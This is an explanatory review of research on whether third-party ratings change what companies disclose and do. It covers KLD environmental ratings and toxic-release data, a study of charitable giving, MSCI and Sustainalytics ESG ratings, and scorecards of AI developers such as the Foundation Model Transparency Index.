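# Third-party ratings and rankings: whether they change what companies disclose and do, from environmental ratings to scorecards of AI developers

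## What is a third-party rating, and how could one change a company?

A third-party rating is a published score or grade given to an organisation by a body that neither owns nor regulates it. Credit agencies grade borrowers, magazines score cars and universities, and specialised firms sell investors scores of companies' environmental and social records. *Shamed and Able* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2007) dates Dun and Bradstreet's company ratings back to 1851 and cites a count of more than 183 public lists in 38 countries that rate or rank companies on their reputation. Since 2023, outside bodies have also scored developers of artificial intelligence.

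Ratings exist because a company knows more than outsiders do about its own pollution, working conditions or safety testing. A rater gathers what it can find and publishes it so that readers can compare companies. For a long time, researchers paid less attention to whether companies then behave differently. Chatterji and Toffel observe that most earlier work looked at how ratings affect sales, share prices and consumers' perceptions.

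Auditors, certifiers and regulators also judge companies from outside. An auditor checks a company's own statements, usually its accounts, against a standard, and the company pays for the work. A certifier decides whether a product or an organisation meets a fixed standard, often for a fee and at the applicant's request. A regulator can fine a company or shut it down, which a rater cannot do. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the economics, Dranove and Jin (2010) point out that a minimum standard does not distinguish among those who pass it, while published quality scores leave every seller in the market and rely on buyers to avoid the bad ones.

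Some cases are hard to classify. When Dranove and Jin wrote, US rules required every public bond to carry a rating from an approved agency, and the bond's issuer chose and paid the agency, which gave it a reason to be generous. The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), the US public register in which plants report their own releases of listed toxic chemicals, is hard to classify for a different reason. The law requires the reports, but the register contains no grades. Raters and researchers use its data to produce scores.

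### How a rater builds a score

Most raters follow the same steps. They choose indicators (single items on which to score a company), measure the company on each, decide how much each should count, and add up the results:

S = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

S is the score, mᵢ is the company's mark on indicator i, and wᵢ is that indicator's weight. The following example uses two invented companies, three indicators, and marks from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

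| Indicator | Weight | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a whistleblowing policy | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Low toxic releases for its industry | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Few penalties from regulators | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **Score** | | **0.55** | **0.58** |

Company B comes out slightly ahead. With equal weights, A would lead by 0.63 to 0.47, even though neither company would have changed what it does. The weights also determine how much a company gains from each kind of improvement. Company B can gain 0.2 by publishing a policy, which might take its lawyers an afternoon. Company A would have to raise its toxic releases score from 0.4 to 0.8 to gain the same amount, which may mean rebuilding a plant.

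A ranking orders the rated organisations, so one can rise only if another falls. It does not show how far apart they are; the top organisation is first whether it leads by 0.03 or 0.3. An organisation can improve every year and still drop if its rivals improve faster.

The raters discussed most below apply the formula differently. KLD (Kinder, Lydenberg, Domini), an early US rater of corporate social responsibility, judged companies' environmental record on 14 yes-or-no items, seven of them "strengths" such as recycling and seven "concerns" such as hazardous waste. KLD's ratings were forerunners of today's ESG ratings, which score a company's environmental, social and governance record or risk and are sold mainly to investors. ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, describes such a rating in *Defined ranking system* (2026) as the provider's "value judgement", reached by an established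 method. ESMA has directly supervised those who issue ESG ratings in the Union since 2 July 2026, as the Austrian financial regulator, the FMA, explains in *ESG Ratings Regulation*.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), led from Stanford University, scores AI developers on what they disclose publicly about their foundation models, the large models on which other businesses build applications. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The AI Safety Index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of advanced technology. An expert panel uses its judgement to give developers letter grades for safety practice.

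### The routes from a score to a company

For a score to matter, somebody must read it and treat the company differently, or somebody inside the company must expect that to happen.

KLD and the ESG raters rate companies for investors. Chatterji and Toffel report that funds built on KLD's ratings held more than $10 billion. In 2006, after KLD downgraded Coca-Cola over labour and environmental practices in the developing world, the US pension manager TIAA-CREF sold more than $50 million of the company's shares. A downgrade can thus lead investors to sell, but a sale only passes the shares to another holder and takes nothing from the company directly. Selling hurts the company if enough holders do it to lower the share price and make new capital more expensive, or if managers dislike the headlines.

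Customers can act more directly, provided they know of the rating. Dranove and Jin repeat the conventional wisdom that good reviews in *Consumer Reports* were critical to the success of Japanese carmakers in the United States in the 1970s. They also note that most people do not know that hospital report cards exist. Customers may respond less when a rating concerns harm to others, because avoiding a polluter's products mostly benefits strangers who live near its plants, whereas the buyer of a reliable car benefits personally.

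University rankings show how applicants and employers can put pressure on a rated organisation. *Rating the Rankings*, by the sociologists Espeland and Sauder (2009), describes educators who criticise the methods of the annual *U.S. News & World Report* rankings and resent their influence, but cannot ignore how a change of rank affects applications and the opinions of alumni and employers. Schools react with anything from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings and fears of dismissal. These reactions suggest that rankings can also influence a school through its managers. Once a manager's bonus depends on the rank, the rank will affect decisions even in a year when no applicant looks at it.

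Chatterji and Toffel start from institutional theory, a branch of sociology which holds that organisations adopt the practices common in their field to keep their legitimacy, the general belief that their conduct is proper. A poor rating threatens that belief, so the company tries to catch up with its competitors. They expect poor ratings to have the most effect on companies that can improve cheaply, which are usually those that have done least so far.

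The press can report a rating to people who would never look it up, and regulators can act on it. A rating may also help bring about a law. Dranove and Jin give a precedent from mandatory disclosure. The United States required publication of cars' rollover risks under an act of 2000, and this helped bring about minimum performance standards in 2005. Rishi Bommasani, who led the FMTI project, described a similar aim in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), where he said the researchers' part was to enable "other actors with greater teeth". A rating that leads to a law can change conduct across an industry even if no company responds to its own score. A study that compares rated with unrated companies would miss this effect, because the law applies to both.

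### When silence counts as bad news

Some economic theory suggests that good companies should need little prompting to disclose. Suppose five companies are worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 to a buyer who cannot tell them apart. If none of them discloses its quality, the buyer offers each the average, 50. The best company can get more by proving that it is worth 100. The average of the remaining four is then 37.5, so the company worth 75 also gains by disclosing. As the companies worth 75 and 50 disclose in turn, the average falls to 25 and then to 12.5, until only the worst company has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this process unravelling. Dranove and Jin credit the result to two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom.

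A seller may disclose everything about quality even without competitors. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a single seller of apples in closed boxes that each hold between 0 and 100. The seller may be vague about the number but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", a rational buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven apples would have earned more by writing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box without a label is empty. The seller foresees that buyers will assume the lowest number consistent with what the seller discloses, and so discloses the exact number.

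To see why the general result holds, let pᵢ be the price buyers would pay for a product they knew to be of quality i. A seller of that quality can always prove it and collect pᵢ, so it will make a vaguer statement only if that brings in at least pᵢ. If sellers of several qualities make the same vague statement, buyers will pay a price between what the worst and the best of their products are worth. The best seller could get more by proving its quality, so it does. The same argument then applies to the remaining sellers, until no two qualities share a statement.

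In practice many companies don't disclose, and Dranove and Jin list the assumptions that fail. One is that disclosure is free. If proof costs 20 in the example above, the company worth 25 would net only 5 by disclosing, so it stays silent and is valued at 12.5, the average of the two silent companies. Only companies above a threshold disclose. The argument also assumes that a company knows its own quality, but one that has never tested for a hazard has nothing to reveal. A duty to publish can even discourage testing, as when a drug company limits its studies of side effects because it would have to report them. Some information also hurts a whole industry. Even the makers of less harmful cigarettes had little wish to publish the long-term harm of smoking.

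Readers can also fail to treat silence as bad news. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence, unless they received repeated feedback on their guesses. The informed players expected this, and their expectations were accurate on average. A laboratory game is much simpler than a stock exchange, but it shows that withholding bad news can work because some people give silence the benefit of the doubt.

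Grossman's result also requires claims to be easy to verify, as a diamond's weight is. His example of a claim that fails this test is a doctor's statement that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody can say exactly what would make it false. Much of what companies publish about their responsibility is more like the doctor's statement.

A rater can partly fix this by scoring nondisclosure as zero. The FMTI's team searched each developer's public material using a fixed procedure and gave no point for an indicator if it found nothing. For some indicators, a developer could still earn the point by explaining why it would not disclose. Readers no longer have to notice what is missing or draw a sceptical inference from it, because the gap lowers the developer's score relative to competitors that disclose.

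Scoring silence as zero is only a partial repair, because the penalty is fixed. Grossman's buyers treat a silent seller as the worst possible seller, but on a 100-point index a company that stays silent about one embarrassing fact loses one point, however bad the fact is. A company with something serious to hide may accept that. Other scoring rules don't penalize silence at all. Chatterji and Toffel warn that where KLD recorded neither strengths nor concerns, it may have found no information. A company that hides its hazardous waste can then receive the same score as a company that has none.

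### Reactivity, disclosure and conduct

Social scientists call it reactivity when people or organisations change because they are being measured. Espeland and Sauder (2007), in *Rankings and Reactivity*, brought the term to the study of public rankings. The change can be good or bad. A hospital that learns from its report card that too many patients die after surgery may retrain its surgeons, or it may turn away the sickest patients. Either response lowers its published death rate. Turning away the sickest patients is gaming, which means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Dranove and Jin cite evidence that report cards have encouraged hospitals to game their scores.

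A company can respond to a rating by changing its disclosure, which is what it makes public about itself, or its conduct, which is what it does, reported or not. Either can change without the other. A chemical plant may cut its emissions without reporting the cut. An AI developer may publish a description of safety tests it has run for years, which informs outsiders but doesn't change the tests. It may also publish a policy that its engineers don't follow.

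The FMTI is designed to measure disclosure, so a developer that reveals it pays its workers less than a living wage still earns the point for revealing it. Bommasani presents transparency as a first step towards more responsible conduct, arguing that regulators cannot ask the right questions without it. That hope is reasonable, but a higher score is direct evidence only of greater transparency. Environmental researchers face a milder version of this problem. Plants report their own emissions to the TRI, so a fall may reflect cleaner production or a new way of estimating. Records of regulators' penalties offer a partial check because companies do not write them.

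### After a rating, or because of it

Companies with poor ratings often score better a few years later. Some would do so even if the ratings had no effect, because of a statistical pattern called regression to the mean. A company's score in any year reflects its usual standard and that year's luck, such as whether it had an accident, a strike or an inspection on a bad day. The lowest scores tend to go to companies with low standards and companies that had bad luck, and the bad luck will not, on average, recur. If half the variance in scores is luck, a company 20 points below average this year will, on average, be about 10 points below next year, even if it is run in the same way.

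New laws and new technology can also make a rating look effective, because they improve rated and unrated companies alike. Researchers usually account for this by comparing the two groups. Suppose emissions fall from 100 to 80 at rated companies and from 100 to 88 at unrated ones over the same years. The rating can explain at most the difference between the two falls, 20 minus 12, or 8, and only if emissions in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

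The effect of a rating is harder to separate from that of other publicity. An oil spill lowers a company's rating, but it also brings press coverage, lawsuits and pressure from shareholders, any of which might have forced a clean-up without the rating. This problem is acute for the AI scorecards. When the FMTI appeared in October 2023, nine of the ten developers it scored had already made voluntary commitments to the US government to manage the risks of AI, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, whose draft included transparency requirements. Because the index scored ten major developers at once, there were also few similar unrated companies to compare them with.

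KLD's history allows a better test. In 2001 and again in 2003, KLD extended its ratings to all the members of broader stock-market indices, so hundreds of companies were rated for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Chatterji and Toffel compared them with companies that KLD never rated. This comparison controls well for new laws and new technology but less well for regression to the mean, because companies with a poor first rating may have been rated in an unusually bad year, and the unrated companies were not selected in that way.

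## Do companies with poor environmental ratings pollute less afterwards?

American companies that received a poor first environmental rating from KLD later reported larger cuts in toxic releases than companies KLD had not rated. Two research teams found this in data from the early 2000s. They disagree about whether a poor rating had more effect than a better one, and both relied on the companies' own pollution figures. A third team found that companies in the early 1990s gave less to charity after KLD praised them for generosity.

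### The companies KLD added in 2001 and 2003

*How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) is the final version of *Shamed and Able*, a study of KLD's expansion. *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015) uses the same expansion and describes it in more detail. KLD added the Russell 1000, an index of the largest listed US companies, in 2001, and the 2,000 smaller companies of the Russell 2000 in 2003. KLD chose which companies to add by size. If companies had instead asked to be rated, those already planning to clean up might have asked first, and their later progress would have made the ratings look effective.

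Chatterji and Toffel studied "several hundred firms" according to their published abstract, and more than 650 according to a draft dated May 2008. They called a rating poor if KLD had recorded at least one environmental concern and no strengths. They compared newly rated companies that had received poor ratings with unrated companies and with newly rated companies that had done better. The poorly rated companies cut their emissions, as reported to the TRI, more than either group. Unrated companies also had to report to the TRI, so the comparison shows the effect of a grade beyond that of raw figures that were already public.

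As Chatterji and Toffel had expected, poorly rated companies with cheap ways to improve responded most. In the draft, they explain that a company with a bad record can copy its competitors or buy technology off the shelf. According to a summary of *How firms respond to being rated* on Boston College's website, companies in highly regulated industries were also more likely to improve.

Sharkey and Bromley collected examples of simple, cheap measures from TRI reports. An electronics company replaced its solder baths every 24 months instead of every 18, which reduced its lead emissions. An electrical equipment maker lowered its margin of error in cutting copper wire from 10% to 7%. A chemicals company sent shift supervisors round every four hours to look for leaks. A company can make such changes within a year of a bad rating, so a quick response is possible. But a company with many cheap options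 may also use them for other reasons, such as a rise in the price of copper. The finding about cheap improvement is therefore evidence of the rating's influence only if equally wasteful unrated companies improved less.

### A difference-in-differences calculation

Chatterji and Toffel made two comparisons, and a poor rating could matter in one but not in the other. The invented figures below show the average toxic releases, in pounds, of three groups of companies before and after a rater publishes its first scores.

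| Group | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor rating | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 0.60 |
| Better rating | 200,000 | 150,000 | 0.75 |
| Unrated | 400,000 | 320,000 | 0.80 |

The poorly rated companies cut their pollution by 400,000 pounds and the unrated ones by only 80,000, but the poorly rated companies also polluted more to begin with. Researchers therefore usually compare proportions. If the poorly rated companies had cut their pollution by 20%, as the unrated ones did, they would have gone from 1,000,000 pounds to 800,000. They ended at 600,000, which is 25% lower, so the estimated effect of a poor rating compared with no rating is a 25% reduction.

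Statistical software does the same sum with logarithms, which turn ratios into differences:

(ln 600,000 − ln 1,000,000) − (ln 320,000 − ln 400,000) = −0.511 + 0.223 = −0.288

Converting back, e^(−0.288) = 0.75, which is again a fall of 25%.

The poorly rated companies ended 20% lower than the better-rated ones (0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.80), which ended about 6% lower than the unrated ones. In this example, any rating reduces pollution a little, and a poor one reduces it more. If the better-rated companies had also ended at 0.60 of their starting level, the poorly rated companies would still have ended 25% lower than the unrated ones, but not because their ratings were poor.

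### How large the fall was, and who made it

Sharkey and Bromley followed 252 companies from 2000 to 2004, all of them either new to KLD's ratings or never rated. Without its control variables, their basic model is

ln(Eᵢₜ + 1) = aᵢ + b·t + c·Pᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + d·Gᵢ,ₜ₋₁

Here Eᵢₜ is the pounds of toxic chemicals that company i reported in year t, aᵢ accounts for everything about the company that stays the same, such as its industry, and b is the yearly trend that all companies share. P equals 1 if KLD rated the company poor in the previous year, and G equals 1 if KLD gave it any other rating. The controls include sales, assets, employees and the number of plants reporting to the TRI.

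The estimates were −1.79 for c and −2.58 for d. Taken literally, a poor rating was associated with emissions 83% lower than the company would otherwise have had, and a better rating with emissions 92% lower. Effects that large are hard to believe, and the same model implies that the average company cut its releases by 58% every year, whatever its rating.

One likely reason is that the estimates use a logarithmic scale, on which a company that goes from 1,000 pounds to zero moves by 6.9, while a company that goes from ten million pounds to one million moves by only 2.3. Small polluters that stop reporting any releases can therefore dominate the result. The estimates are better evidence that rated companies' reported emissions fell relative to those of unrated companies than of the size of that fall.

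Chatterji and Toffel found that poorly rated companies cut pollution more than better-rated ones. Sharkey and Bromley estimated a larger cut among the better-rated companies, but the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). It is therefore unclear whether companies cut pollution because a poor rating shames them or simply because someone has started watching them.

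The second study doesn't have enough data to overturn the first. Only about 8% of its 854 yearly observations, or roughly 70, come from companies with a poor rating. Its "better" group is also mostly companies for which KLD recorded neither strengths nor concerns, so we can learn little from it about companies that KLD praised. When Sharkey and Bromley counted each company's strengths and concerns instead, the number of concerns had a significant effect and the number of strengths generally did not, which is closer to what Chatterji and Toffel found. Both studies found that poorly rated companies cut their reported emissions relative to unrated ones. A larger sample with more poorly rated companies could settle whether those companies also cut emissions more than other rated companies.

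### When competitors have ratings too

Sharkey and Bromley mainly wanted to know whether a company responds when its competitors are rated. It might for several reasons. Investors and customers who want to avoid a poorly rated company have more alternatives if its competitors also have ratings. Good ratings show which companies are worth copying. An unrated company may cut its pollution early because it expects to be rated next.

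Sharkey and Bromley identified each company's competitors using a method that compares the wording of product descriptions in companies' annual filings with the US stock-market regulator. They calculated the share of those competitors that KLD had rated. On average, each additional percentage point in that share was associated with 6.6% lower emissions. The drop came from rated companies, as unrated companies showed no clear response overall.

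The response also depended on the industry. The table shows the change in emissions associated with a one-percentage-point increase in the share of competitors that are rated, converted from Sharkey and Bromley's coefficients. "None clear" means the estimate could easily be due to chance.

| Company's own rating | Weak competition | Strong competition | Light regulation | Heavy regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
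| Poor | None clear | −32% | None clear | −26% |
| Any other rating | −7% | −11% | −9% | −11% |
| Unrated | None clear | None clear | None clear | −7% |

Unrated companies also cut emissions as KLD rated more of their competitors, but only in heavily regulated industries, which here include mining, paper, chemicals, oil refining, metals and utilities. If unrated companies improve because of a rating, comparing them with rated companies understates the rating's effect.

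Poorly rated companies responded to their competitors' ratings only where competition was strong or regulation was heavy. A company has a reason to care about ratings when a regulator or customer can punish it. Sharkey and Bromley conclude that policymakers should use ratings to complement regulation and competition, not replace them.

The estimates for poorly rated companies are fragile, however. If each additional percentage point of rated competitors cut a company's emissions by 32%, ten more points would cut them by 98%. Sharkey and Bromley also report in a footnote that, in the same model, poorly rated companies in competitive industries raised their emissions relative to unrated companies when the share of rated competitors was average (26%). By the model's coefficients, a poor rating goes with lower emissions only once KLD has rated about 47% of a company's competitors. Sharkey and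 Bromley suggest that these companies may have put their markets ahead of the environment. The 70 observations may also be too few to divide between two kinds of industry.

Sharkey and Bromley's results also do not directly confirm that poorly rated companies improve more in regulated industries. Before adding competitors to their model, they found no significant difference between poorly rated companies in heavily and lightly regulated industries. Regulation made a difference only in combination with the share of competitors that were rated.

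The effect of that share is also hard to separate from other changes over time, because the share rose as KLD expanded. Sharkey and Bromley controlled for declines in competitors' emissions, which would reflect a new technology spreading through an industry, and the results barely changed. They acknowledge that only random assignment could show definitively that rated competitors caused the cuts.

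### Can the pollution figures be trusted?

TRI figures show what companies disclose about their pollution, which may differ from how much they actually pollute. US law requires a plant in a covered industry to report if it has more than ten employees and uses any of some 650 listed chemicals above a threshold. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspects plants and fines those that break the reporting rules. Nobody has independent measurements for all these plants, so researchers cannot check the reports directly.

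Sharkey and Bromley tested indirectly whether the reported cuts in emissions were real. Companies should be less willing to understate their emissions where inspectors visit often, so if the cuts were false, they should be smaller in states with many inspections. The researchers divided the states at the median inspection rate and found no sign of this. If anything, rated companies reported slightly larger cuts in the states with more inspections. Sharkey and Bromley conclude that misreporting happens but is not the main explanation for the cuts.

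The test provides weak evidence. It assigns each company to the state of its headquarters, although its plants may be elsewhere. The inspection rates come from 2009, at least five years after the emissions, because earlier data were not readily available. They also cover hazardous waste inspections, which may not involve checking a plant's TRI figures.

The estimate is also very imprecise. For poorly rated companies, the difference between the two groups of states is −0.23 with a standard error of 1.57, so the data are compatible with anything from about −3.3 to +2.8. In states with few inspections, the estimated effect of a poor rating is −1.39. A difference of +1.39, which is within that range, would mean that a poor rating had no effect in well-inspected states, as one would expect if the cuts were fictitious.

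Sharkey and Bromley also argue that if companies were gaming the ratings, their ratings would improve without their emissions falling. Among the rated companies in their sample, the share with good or mixed ratings instead fell from 11.5% in 2001 to 4.7% in 2004, while average emissions dropped steeply. But both figures could have fallen without any company changing, because KLD added the smaller companies of the Russell 2000 in 2003. Small companies tend to emit less, and a rater may notice less about them, good or bad.

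Honest reports can mislead too. A plant that reduces its use of a chemical to just below the reporting threshold may stop reporting it, and its recorded releases fall to zero. The studies measure releases in total pounds, so a company that replaces a large amount of a mild chemical with a small amount of a dangerous one appears to improve. More frequent inspections would not necessarily reveal these changes, or a change in how a plant estimates its releases.

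Companies can also move their pollution. The TRI covers only plants in the United States, so a company that shifts a dirty process to a factory or supplier abroad reports lower releases. If it sells a plant, the pollution continues under another owner's name. Sharkey and Bromley control for the number of plants a company reports, which accounts for ordinary sales and purchases. But a company that sells the dirtiest of its ten plants loses a tenth of its plants and perhaps half of its emissions, and the control doesn't correct for that. If the company sold the plant because of the rating, the rating did change its conduct, but it didn't reduce pollution near the plant.

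### Bad years and other explanations

Regression to the mean casts more doubt on the finding that poorly rated companies improved most than on the finding that rated companies improved. KLD counted substantial emissions among its environmental concerns, so one unusually dirty year could earn a company a poor rating, and its emissions would then tend to fall anyway. Companies with better ratings would tend to have had an unusually clean year, so their emissions should rise slightly. Chance alone would therefore make poorly rated companies appear to improve more than the others, as Chatterji and Toffel found.

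Luck alone would not produce the pattern Sharkey and Bromley found, in which better-rated companies also cut their emissions relative to unrated ones, by at least as much as poorly rated companies did. Their result makes it less likely that luck explains the whole response to KLD's ratings, but it is not evidence that shame explains the rest.

The best check would be to follow the companies for many years before the ratings began and see whether the poorly rated ones had always polluted more. Sharkey and Bromley's data start in 2000, which leaves little time before KLD's first expansion. They end in 2004 because nobody continued the company-level database. Since emissions are measured a year after each rating, the companies that KLD added in 2003 contribute only one year of evidence. The data therefore can't show whether the cuts lasted, and Sharkey and Bromley raise the possibility that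 companies grow used to the scrutiny.

The rated companies were also generally larger than the unrated ones, because KLD chose companies by size. Large companies may have been cutting pollution faster anyway, for instance because campaigners and journalists watch them more closely. The term aᵢ in the model removes a fixed difference between large and small companies, but not a difference in how fast their pollution was changing.

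Sharkey and Bromley also had to assume that emissions followed a straight-line trend. They could not adjust for each year separately because most of the new ratings arrived in two years, which made the effects of the ratings too hard to distinguish from those of the years themselves. If a slump in production lowered emissions in one of those years, the estimated effect of the ratings could include that drop. They did check that the yearly averages fell in a roughly straight line, which makes a large error of this kind less likely.

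### Companies that gave less after a good rating

Lewis and Carlos (2022), in *Avoiding the Appearance of Virtue*, studied how KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, affected charitable giving rather than pollution. KLD rated a company as generous if it gave at least 1.5% of its pretax profits to charity. One of KLD's founders hoped companies without this rating would give more to earn it.

Lewis and Carlos report in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that companies KLD rated as generous reduced their average giving from just over 2% to about 1.5%, while the others did not respond. The difference in differences is thus a fall of roughly half a percentage point, or a quarter of what the generous companies had been giving. The sample consisted of 379 companies, according to a press release from BYU Marriott (2022), the business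 school where both researchers work.

Lewis and Carlos show that the generous companies had given more than the others for many years before the rating existed. This answers the objection that the result is regression to the mean, with KLD's threshold picking out companies that had just had an unusually generous year. The same check is hard to make in the pollution data.

Lewis and Carlos explain the fall by what investors wanted at the time. In the early 1990s, the dominant view was that a company existed to make money for its shareholders, so investors took a reputation for generosity as a sign that managers were giving their money away. In their CLS Blue Sky Blog post, Lewis and Carlos report that analysts and institutional investors did penalise companies with favourable ratings, but only after the companies had begun to cut back. They infer that managers expected the penalty.

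Investors reacted similarly to another list, the annual *100 Best Corporate Citizens*. Lewis and Carlos compared companies that narrowly made the list with companies that narrowly missed it. BYU Marriott's *Not making a top 100 corporate ranking is better than just making the cut* (2019) reports that those on the list lost 1.3% of their value on the day of the announcement, relative to the near misses. Companies just either side of the cut-off should be similar, so this is good evidence that praise for social responsibility can lower a company's value. It does not show that such a loss changed any company's giving.

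A simpler explanation for at least part of the fall in giving is that managers may have learnt that 1.5% was enough to keep the generous rating and cut back to about that level. The average ended close to 1.5%. Managers who wanted to avoid the label would have had to go below that threshold, but the averages cannot separate the two motives. Lewis and Carlos did find larger cuts where the conflict between generosity and shareholder value was more conspicuous, which favours their account that managers were avoiding the label.

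### Why pollution and giving went different ways

Companies with poor environmental ratings cut their emissions afterwards, and rated companies without a poor rating also improved. Companies that KLD rated as generous gave less to charity afterwards, and those that missed that rating did not change their giving. The studies measured different outcomes in different decades, so they do not contradict each other outright, but they rule out the simple view that every company wants a good score.

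Much of the difference probably comes from what shareholders stood to gain. A poor environmental rating is unwelcome even to investors who don't care about the environment because, as Sharkey and Bromley point out, it may signal future clean-up bills, wasteful old technology or trouble with regulators. Ethical and ordinary investors therefore want the same thing from a polluter, at least while the improvements are cheap, whereas they wanted opposite things from a donor in 1991. Companies that missed the generous rating also weren't being accused of anything, since most people do not think worse of a company for giving 1% of its profits to charity.

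In *Board reform versus profits*, a study of how companies adopt governance practices, Rowley, Shipilov and Greve also say that early findings on how companies react to ratings diverge. They propose that companies give a public rating lower priority than their established profit goals. This idea fits both the cuts in giving and the finding that poorly rated polluters respond most when improvement is cheap. It remains a hypothesis for these cases because no study has compared pollution and giving at the same companies in the same years.

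If the hypothesis is right, old results about pollution and philanthropy should hold now only to the extent that investors want the same things as before. In the BYU Marriott release, Lewis and Carlos say they do not expect to find the same drop in giving today, because people now expect more of companies than profit. They do expect good ratings to backfire on issues that still divide the public, such as race, gender, immigration and the environment. A company whose investors or customers dislike environmental campaigning might now prefer to avoid a high environmental score. Neither study of KLD's environmental ratings found this pattern in the early 2000s.

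## Do current ESG ratings move investors and managers?

An ESG rating can change a company through its investors only if the rater changes the rating, funds then buy or sell the company's shares, the share price or cost of borrowing moves, and managers respond. Researchers studying the years since 2013 have found that some funds trade on ratings and that share prices fall after a downgrade. The last step is the weakest. Companies tend to publish more or adjust their governance, but there is much less evidence that they cut pollution.

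### Funds follow the grade

*The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2023) studied 4,679 rating changes at 3,665 listed American companies between 2013 and 2020. The ratings came from MSCI, a leading provider, which scores each company from 0 to 10 against others in its industry and converts the score into one of seven grades, from CCC to AAA. A grade can change because the company's practices changed, because MSCI revised its view of the risks, or because competitors improved.

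The researchers identified American share funds with words such as "ESG", "green" or "sustain" in their name or strategy. Two years after a company's downgrade, these funds owned on average 13.1% less of the company than they had a month before the downgrade. After an upgrade, they owned 17.1% more. Their holdings showed no trend in the year before a rating change, and the result barely changed when the researchers controlled for media scandals. Both checks make it likely that the ratings caused the trades.

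The funds traded slowly, and their trading did not detectably depend on how far the underlying score had moved or whether the company had changed its practices. Berg and colleagues infer that funds trade mainly to comply with their own rules, such as a minimum average grade. A fund that took a downgrade as a sign of hidden trouble would sell at once, and sell more after a larger one.

MSCI's ratings explained what these American ESG funds held, and the scores from four other major raters (Moody's, Sustainalytics, ISS and S&P Global) explained nothing more once the researchers had accounted for MSCI's. Raters often disagree about the same company, which could lead investors to act on conflicting scores, but these funds largely avoided that by following MSCI.

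### Do investors read the score or the facts beneath it?

In March 2016 the research firm Morningstar began giving more than 20,000 mutual funds, which held over $8 trillion, one to five globes for the sustainability of the companies they owned. Hartzmark and Sussman point out in *Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (2019) that the globes contained no new information, because Sustainalytics' company scores, the funds' holdings and Morningstar's fund categories were all already public.

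Hartzmark and Sussman estimate that low sustainability grades led to net withdrawals of more than $12 billion from funds, and high grades led to net inflows of more than $24 billion. Participants in their experiments expected sustainable funds to perform better, but the researchers found no evidence that highly graded funds did.

That money moved between funds, so it would affect companies only if fund managers then changed which shares they held. Kiesel and Schnitzler (2024), in *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?*, cite work by Gantchev and colleagues showing that funds did buy more shares in sustainable companies to attract investors.

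A second natural experiment began at the end of 2018, when Sustainalytics replaced its company scores with a risk rating and changed the best possible score from 100 to 0. If it had only reversed the scale, a good company's score would have dropped from 80 to 20, and a poor company's would have risen from 40 to 60. An investor who looked only at the number would have sold the good company and bought the poor one.

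Rzeźnik, Hanley and Pelizzon found that investors treated a lower number as a downgrade. Kiesel and Schnitzler report that, in a study using data from Robinhood, a trading app for private investors, these apparent downgrades reduced share prices by 1.08% within a month. According to Berg and colleagues, the pressure on prices had subsided after five months. Sustainalytics had also changed its method, so some sellers may have been reacting to a real change in its opinion. But the recovery suggests that many had misread the scale and that better-informed investors eventually corrected the price. Such a brief fall matters little to a company unless it is raising money at the time.

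### What a downgrade costs

Share price declines lasted longer after MSCI downgrades. Berg and colleagues estimate that a downgraded company's shares returned 2.37 percentage points less over the following year than they would have without the downgrade. Upgrades had a weaker and slower effect.

For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of about $237 million, which is hard to attribute to ESG funds alone. On average, these funds owned 0.059% of a company before its downgrade, which would be $5.9 million here. Selling 13.1% of that stake would amount to less than $0.8 million. In September 2020 the funds held only $71 billion of a $36 trillion market. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the funds' trades caused the price falls, and suggest that other investors may also respond to ratings.

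Bad news about the company could also explain part of the fall. In *ESG News, Future Cash Flows, and Firm Value*, Krüger, Derrien and colleagues (2025) found that financial analysts cut their profit forecasts after negative environmental, social or governance news, mostly because they expected lower sales.

Downgrades that MSCI withheld help separate the effect of a rating from the effect of the facts behind it. According to an account published by MIT Sloan, when MSCI suppressed a warranted downgrade of a $10 billion company, the company avoided losing roughly $300 million to $400 million in market value over the following months. If that estimate is right, the published rating itself affects market value. Withholding downgrades also means that a company's conduct can get worse without its investors learning of it from the rater.

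Lenders seem to care about ratings too. Steffen's *Do Debt Investors Care about ESG Ratings?* reports early results from a study of a rater's change of method. Loan spreads, the interest charged above a benchmark rate, rose by about 12.5% for downgraded companies relative to other companies, which would turn a spread of 4 percentage points into 4.5. Those figures come from trading in existing loans, so a company would pay the higher rate only when it next borrowed.

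### What managers do about it

Berg and colleagues found no significant change in companies' capital spending over the two years after an ESG rating upgrade or downgrade. If a downgrade made capital more expensive, a company should invest less.

They also looked at MSCI's separate scores for how well a company manages environmental, social and governance issues. After a downgrade, companies improved their governance, which is how a company is run and supervised, but not their environmental or social management. After an upgrade, their governance scores slipped. The researchers suggest that governance is the cheapest and least controversial thing to fix.

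Even the governance result is uncertain. The scores are MSCI's opinions, based partly on what companies disclose, and they feed into the rating. Regression to the mean would also make scores fall after an upgrade and rise after a downgrade. Upgraded companies averaged 6.19 on governance just after the upgrade, compared with 5.34 for all companies, so some decline was likely anyway.

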